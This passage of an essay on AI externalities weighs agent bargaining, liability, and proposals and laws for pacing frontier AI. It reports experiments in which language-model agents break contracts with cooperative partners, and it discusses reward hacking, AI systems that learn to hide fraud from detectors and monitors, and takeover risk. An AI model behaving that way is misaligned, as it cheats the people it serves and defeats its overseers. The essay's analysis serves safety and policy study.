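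Shahidi and colleagues doubt that cheap agents will always make markets work better. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers may receive so many tailored applications that they struggle to choose well. Complaints that are just as easy to file could overwhelm a court in the same way. One person could also use agents to pose as a thousand victims. And if a company provides the agent, the agent may steer users toward the company's interests, which would be a serious problem for anyone using it to bargain with that company.

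Krier would keep the state. Courts would still enforce the agents' contracts, and democratic politics would decide who starts with which rights. He notes that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell the right to clean air cheaply. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen, so governments would have to forbid such acts.

### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that there is an externality bargaining can't fix even when negotiation is free. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all of the savings, but workers are also customers. They then have less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

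In their model, N identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces the firms' combined sales by

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × wage

where λ is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the share of lost income that workers recover from new jobs or benefits. Each firm bears only ℓ/N of the loss that it causes. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Except where the results fall below 0 or above 1,

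share automated if each firm decides alone = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that gives the highest total profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

To see what this means, take seven firms, each with an initial payroll of 100. Following one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30 percent of what they lose, and k equals the wage. The formulas then give these results:

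| | Tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit | Workers' income per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Firms maximize total profit | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | +1.6 | 54.5 |

Both owners and workers are worse off when each firm decides alone than they would be if every firm stopped at automating 35 percent of its tasks. But if all seven firms promise to stop there, a firm that breaks its promise and automates 65 percent raises its gain from 6.1 to 10.6, while each of the others loses 1.5. Automating 65 percent is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so seeing the danger does not help. More productive AI widens the gap between the two rates, because firms then automate partly to take customers from one another, and these gains cancel out when all of them do it.

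Giving every worker an AI agent would not solve the problem either. The agents might negotiate severance pay from the workers' own employer, which would reduce the excess automation, but the severance would have to replace all the income the workers lost to eliminate it. Much of the damage falls on rival firms, which have no part in the negotiation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. But they assume that firms can't observe one another's automation or make binding agreements about it. Monitoring and enforcement are among the costs that AI agents might reduce. If the seven firms could check on one another, and a court would enforce a contract that took effect only when all seven had signed, each would have a reason to sign. If six signatures were enough, the seventh firm would not sign, because it would gain 9.1 by staying out and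 6.1 by joining.

The conclusion is more convincing for a whole economy. Seven firms rarely sell half of everything their workers buy, so the lost sales would fall on thousands of firms. A contract would have to include all of them and every newcomer, and competition authorities might treat it as an illegal cartel. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead recommend taxing each automated task by the amount it causes other firms to lose. In this example, the tax would be 30 percent of the wage.

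The model shows how such a trap could work, but not that the economy is in one. If workers moved to better-paid jobs, so that η was above 1, firms would automate too little instead of too much.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down. Each company would be similarly tempted to break the agreement, because doing so could give it a lead. But an agreement that outsiders could verify and enforce is more realistic among AI companies than among all employers, because only a few companies build the most capable systems.

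### Experiments with contracts between AI agents

Whether agents can replace human negotiators also depends on how well they write contracts and whether they keep them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models, one as customer and one as supplier, negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. Each model had private information. Prices changed at random, food spoiled, and some deliveries went missing.

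The models negotiated good contracts when little could go wrong. But in one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models rarely included terms for what to do if something went wrong unless the researchers prompted them to.

The models also broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of runs, and they kept doing so when the contract was easy to fulfill. Instructions not to cheat, or penalties and similar incentives, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. But the models then earned much less, so an owner who cared only about profit would have a reason to leave such instructions out.

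*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcement helps. In its game, two players cross a four-by-four board of colored squares and spend a chip of the matching color on each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without a contract, the models failed to keep 32 percent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for one of the Qwen models.

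The models could also negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a computer program recorded the terms and moved the chips automatically. In another, the contract was the players' conversation, which a separate AI judge consulted before each move. The program raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. The table shows how often both players finished on boards where neither could finish alone.

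| Type of agreement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 79% |
| Conversation interpreted by an AI judge | 46% |

The contracts written in ordinary language seem to have made the players complacent. Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 chips on average. Players with these contracts arranged fewer additional trades, often because they believed the contract already covered what they needed.

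On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player scored 68 percent more with a program-enforced contract than without one. This supports Krier's hope that contracts can help people in a weak bargaining position. But when players negotiated over points instead of chips, on 39 percent of these boards only one player received any points from the other.

Wyse and colleagues note that they tested only two-player games between identical models, which never dealt with each other repeatedly and so could not build reputations. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones may negotiate better. Enforcement would still be harder outside the game. A program can easily check whether a chip has moved, but a contract over the town's river would depend on a sensor that the factories have a reason to fool.

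More capable negotiators may also bring larger risks. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a breakdown in bargaining between very powerful AI systems could be catastrophic even if each system faithfully served its owners.

### Whether customers will make AI safe

Some problems may need no bargaining, because developers can make money by fixing failures that hurt their own customers. Krier makes this argument about reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score through a trick instead of doing the task. No company wants an agent that does this, so he expects competition to favor developers who prevent it.

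Optimists extend the argument to other ways in which AI might pursue the wrong goals. Climate change is hard to stop because the people who burn fuel bear hardly any of the damage. But a company that uses a badly behaved AI system, like one that employs a dishonest bookkeeper, will probably be among the first to lose money, and companies already pay for audits to avoid such losses. Optimists also expect many medium-sized accidents before AI could cause a catastrophe, and think these would give businesses and officials reason to act.

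Pessimists reply that companies will fix only the failures they can see. Suppose an AI bookkeeper commits fraud and its developer trains it with penalties for doing so. Reported fraud then falls. The system may have become honest, or it may have learned to commit fraud only when nobody will notice. Most companies would have little reason to pay to find out which. Regulators might even require this kind of training, since it reduces reported failures.

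Pessimists compare fixes that merely hide an AI system's faults to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription may help a patient while resistant bacteria spread. A hidden fault might do little damage until AI systems ran much of the economy. By then, the harm would fall on everyone, including people who had never bought the system. The argument requires only that hiding a fault be easier than fixing it, not that AI improve suddenly.

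Both sides could be right about different failures. A buyer has a reason to keep looking for a hidden fault that costs them money, but may never look for one that mainly harms other people. Volkswagen's customers had cars that drove well, while other people breathed the exhaust. Similarly, a shop may be happy with an AI system that exaggerates what the shop's products can do. Market pressure should therefore do more to make AI serve its operator than to make it serve everyone it affects.

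The attack on Hugging Face was only partly an externality, because it harmed OpenAI as well as an outside company. OpenAI therefore had strong commercial reasons to prevent it, but still missed the warnings.

AI could also help find real cures. If researchers can reproduce a failure and measure it, AI agents could test many possible fixes at once, so a repair that would take people months might take days. This would shorten the correction delay, but mostly for failures that people already know about. The agents also need a score to compare fixes, and that score is another proxy objective. If it counts only the fraud that a detector catches, the agents may choose a fix that teaches the bookkeeper to evade the detector. People would still have to check the fix in other ways, and as the agents became faster, this check could take most of the remaining time.

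### The conditions that AI could restore

AI could help correction most by giving people enough time to respond. If it sped up the overseer's revisions as much as it sped up the optimizer, the town in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would be as safe as before.

For this to work, every slow step in a correction would have to speed up. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could help groups reach decisions faster by considering many people's views in parallel. That might have helped the Beaver committee, which worked for sixteen months. But even if AI had cut that to a day, 27 of the 43 months between the London fog and the Clean Air Act would have remained. Ministers were reluctant to act, and once they did, people still had to convert their fireplaces.

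Before anyone can bargain over a harm, somebody has to discover it and be able to detect when it occurs. The family's agent can charge for diesel fumes only if somebody has found that they make asthma worse and can tell when a truck passes. AI may help with both the discovery and the detection.

Agents could also make it easier for people to be heard, especially those too busy or scattered to organize. But agents alone could not give people leverage. A better negotiator would not have made the hand-loom weavers' work harder to replace. Chickens and people not yet born can't appoint an agent, so somebody else would have to choose one for them and set its goals.

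Cheaper bargaining also doesn't make permanent harm reversible. Money can compensate a fishery for a bad season, but it can't bring back an extinct species or a dead person, and a company can't pay for damage far larger than everything it owns. A reader commenting on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out that bargaining over the risk of an AI takeover would require strong property rights, but a takeover could destroy the governments that enforce them. Surviving victims would then have no court to enforce their contracts.

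## Rules that act before the harm

Some disasters could leave no court to order compensation or no company able to pay it, so rules against them have to take effect beforehand. Governments already make many such rules. For example, they license drugs and inspect elevators without waiting for someone to get hurt. For most other harms, they rely on liability, which lets injured people sue afterward.

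### When liability works

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability, like regulation, can prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful from the start. Under liability the firm decides which precautions are worth their cost, while under regulation an official does.

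In Shavell's comparison, liability has the advantage when firms understand the risks of their work better than officials do. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts spend money only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit every firm. Regulation has the advantage when a firm could do more damage than it can pay for, or when it might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is spread over many people or nobody can trace it. Shavell concluded that many risks call for both.

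Choosing between liability and regulation is hard for advanced AI because there are strong reasons for each. Developers know far more about their systems than any official does, which favors liability. But the damage could exceed the developers' assets, and some of it would be hard to trace to its source, which favors regulation.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a system that could do $100 billion in damage. The firm can't lose more than it has, so it would bear at most 1 percent of the damage. Suppose also that the accident has a 2 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that a $10 million precaution would halve it. The precaution lowers society's expected loss by $100 million, ten times what it costs. It lowers the firm's expected loss by only $1 million, so a firm that thinks only about money won't buy it. A court can't fix this by awarding higher damages, because the firm couldn't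 pay them.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion, but most of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out just when the victims needed to be paid.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes that courts charge companies for part of a catastrophe before it happens. Under American law, victims generally have to prove that the company was careless by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system at all doesn't count as one. Weil would instead apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply it to blasting with explosives.

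The other gap, as in the example above, is damage too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would address it with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a huge one, the company would pay for both the harm it did and the risk it took.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million in damage. To make the company bear the full expected cost of the disaster, the court must add $10 billion to the $50 million, because the company will pay only one time in ten. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 100 chance, the court would have to add $100 billion, which it probably couldn't collect. Weil's method therefore works best for systems that tend to cause smaller accidents before a disaster,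 and does little about a system that causes none.

To ensure that someone can pay, Weil suggests that legislatures require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. In the earlier example, a policy for the full $100 billion would cost at least $200 million a year without the precaution and about $100 million with it. The firm would then spend $10 million on the precaution to save $100 million in premiums. An insurer could also refuse to cover the system, which would stop the firm from running it. But insurers can cover only so much. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion after an accident, and federal law caps the operators' liability at that level. No insurer could pay for human extinction, and nobody would be left to receive the money.

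Weil accepts that his proposal needs changes in the law, and he expects that legislatures are more likely than courts to make them. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The size of the awards also raises a constitutional problem. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards would be valid if they exceeded compensation by more than a single-digit ratio, and the ratio in the example is 200 to 1. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Unless a legislature acted first, companies would learn the rule only after the first case had gone through the courts, which could take years.

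The attack on Hugging Face was close to what Weil means by a near miss. The direct damage was small, so ordinary compensation would be small too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a court accepted that estimate, Weil's rule would charge OpenAI for some of the risk. Amodei asks for less than Weil does. He would keep the ordinary rule that companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and add regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

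### The ozone treaty

The best historical example of early action is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing.

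In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

They knew less then than people often assume. Computer models predicted that emissions at the 1980 rate would thin the ozone layer by an average of about 9 percent in the second half of the twenty-first century. But nobody had established that ozone was falling worldwide, and scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. That same month, research aircraft were collecting strong evidence that chlorine was to blame, but the team announced its first results on September 30, two weeks after the signing. Governments had acted on a well-developed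 theory and one alarming observation that the theory had not predicted. They tightened the rules as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

The treaty prevented most of the harm. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The United Nations' scientific assessment of 2022 projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery will still have taken most of a century from the first warning, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a hundred years.

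Several things made the treaty easier to agree on. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Officials could count the tonnes produced. Other gases already worked in spray cans. Replacements for refrigerators weren't ready, but chemists knew which compounds to try. American officials estimated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of the cuts. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and poorer countries that joined got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, funding.

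Some of this carries over to AI. Few companies build the strongest models, and auditors can count computer chips roughly as officials counted tonnes of CFCs. The main difference is that substitutes for CFCs still kept refrigerators cold, whereas the ability to do difficult work without supervision is both what makes an AI system dangerous and much of what customers are paying for.

### Proposals to slow the most advanced AI

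In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how soon AI systems reach given levels of capability. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such pacing. Amodei's September essay adopted the phrase. In June, he had already called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

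Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares using those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work would greatly reduce the risk, which is again the argument about option value.

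His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he outlines a law with five elements and still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the details. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers might have to wait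 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new leading model in research on more capable ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI altogether.

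*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes four options a government might use to enforce a slower pace of AI development. "Compute" here means the use of the chips that train and run AI.

| Option | Example | What auditors must check | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | That none goes to training or research | Companies may prepare training data for later |
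| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each company uses its compute for | Slows progress most at the early, safer stage |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help build new ones | Which models do AI research | Has the same problem of timing |
| Limit on risk | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself | Assessors must rely on judgment, and companies will press them |

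Auditors can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the publication rule is meant to solve this problem. If a company has to publish everything it does with its safety compute, it gains little by using that compute for capability research, because its competitors get the results too.

The group considers the limit on risk the best option in principle but the hardest to carry out. It admits that a risk of 1 percent a month is enormous. American aviation rules allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

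IFP, a think tank, proposes that officials set thresholds in advance for the automation of AI research, and push a company to move resources elsewhere only if the company crosses one. This would avoid slowing down for a danger that never appeared.

### A risk limit with a deadline

A government that limits risk also wants to know how long the limit will delay progress, since a rival may catch up in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise both a maximum risk and a maximum delay.

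His model covers the period between an AI system that can do all the work of software engineers and one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company divides its compute among customers, research on capability and research on safety. The chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI depends on all of this:

danger per month = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) ÷ protection from safety research

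The first danger grows with the time spent at each level of capability. The second depends only on how far capability advances, so going slowly helps only by giving safety research more time to build up protection.

Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The deadline allows every level of capability to arrive up to 12 months late, which makes 30 months in total. Without protection, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's standard productivity, and the whole task would take 17.2 months, well within the 30 available. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the standard, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

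This is a minimum, because it leaves no compute for developing the model, so Gan looks for a plan that allows both safety research and development. The company first spends a year on safety research alone, then develops the model at the original pace, a year late. By then the company's compute has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the standard.

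| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan of this type that keeps both promises, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8 percent and the 75 percent are illustrative figures, not forecasts, so they support slowing down less strongly than they seem to. They rest on judgments that the AI Futures Project offered as a worked example: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a reduction to 40 percent under good regulation, and a year before a rival catches up. Gan then set the productivity of safety research, which he notes nobody has measured, so that a 12-month pause would produce that reduction. Other people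 put the danger at full speed much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 25 percent. AI researchers' median answer to similar questions in surveys was between 5 and 10 percent.

The loss of 13 percent is also larger than it sounds, because customers get nothing for 30 months under that plan. The five-year figure is small because compute and quality grow so fast in the model that most of the value comes near the end. The model also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, although a company without customers for that long would struggle to pay for it.

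A milder policy shifts additional compute from serving customers to safety research without delaying development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months.

The model's more reliable results concern what pacing depends on. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, the minimum shares of compute would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points. If half of what researchers learn about early models no longer applies to the final ones, the plan requires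 safety research to be more productive than the standard. A regulator who wants to promise both safety and speed therefore needs evidence about how much safety research reduces danger and how much of that research carries over to stronger models.

The type of rule also determines what remains uncertain. Fixed shares of compute set the dates at which capabilities arrive, but the danger still depends on how well safety research goes. A ceiling limits the danger and makes the dates depend on safety research instead. In Gan's simulation, the ceiling would delay some level of capability by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as in the standard case, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government worried about rivals would probably abandon the ceiling long before then.

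### The rules in place by December 2026

The rules that governments had actually adopted were much weaker than these proposals.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Before or after harm | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, powers to enforce them since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Both | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
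| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a safety plan and report serious incidents | Mostly before | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | A company can't defend itself in court by arguing that the AI acted on its own | After | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly before | Yes, from that date |
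| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | Before | No |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. But developers don't need its approval to release a model, so the office can order a withdrawal only after the model is on the market.

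American states have moved faster than Congress, with laws in California and New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's SB 53 requires each company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and keep to it. The company writes the plan, so the law doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further than both states, with regular reports on a developer's overall risk and at least one independent evaluator.

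President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord rightly applies before any harm occurs, but nobody can enforce it in court. It can still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised to admit an auditor will find it embarrassing to refuse one. Anthropic has also voluntarily given researchers from METR access to its new models. Six of them have had access since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

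None of the American rules in the table lets an official stop a dangerous model before its release. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing with essentially no further preparation. A commenter on its blog disagrees, arguing that Congress would probably have to pass a new law because no existing statute mentions limits on compute or capability. Punto Informatico suggests that such a law is more likely to pass under the new Democratic majority in Congress, though Trump could veto it.

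### Rivals who do not slow down

The most common objection is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials also objected, speaking of a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

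The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. On this estimate, the United States could slow down alone for perhaps a year, and might even lengthen its lead if it used the time to protect its models from theft. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would also restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

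These are reasonable replies to the claim that any delay means defeat, but they support only a short delay. A longer one needs an agreement with China. The ozone treaty shows that an agreement can make staying out expensive. But many people expect AI to give a country a decisive military advantage, which no country expected from CFCs. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

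### Regulators who know less than firms

Shavell's point about knowledge applies fully to rules made in advance. An official who has never trained a large model has to judge which one is dangerous, and the companies that know most have a reason to make their own models look safe. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company could not easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. He also thinks evaluators inside companies have had less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

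A regulator can respond by limiting something easier to observe, such as the share of compute spent on research. But compute is a proxy for danger, and companies would try to get more capability out of the compute they were still allowed. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the limits as auditors measure what the models can do. The regulator then has the same problem as the overseer in the factory town, who has to see the state of the river and revise the objective often enough. With an adaptive speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the regulator can know less about the firm's motives, but somebody still has to measure the scale of the technology.

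### Power over the limits

A government that can block a model could use a safety rule to punish a company it dislikes or reward one that supports it. The AI Futures Project considers its own preferred option, the limit on risk, especially open to this abuse. An assessor who wrongly failed a company could call it a matter of judgment, and the company would struggle to prove bias. By contrast, a minimum share of compute applies equally to everyone, and cheating on it is easier to expose.

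Companies could gain power too. An agreement among the few leading developers on how fast to advance might protect them from new competitors as well as protecting the public from their models. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. If development paused and all compute went to serving customers, today's leaders would keep their lead and their income.

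To reduce this danger, a legislature could choose limits that outsiders can check, publish the reasons for each decision, let companies appeal to a court, and give the law an expiry date. Each of these measures has a drawback. Appeals take time, and an expiry date gives companies a reason to wait for the law to lapse. The fixed shares of compute that are hardest to abuse also slow development mainly early on, but in Gan's scenario, if development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.
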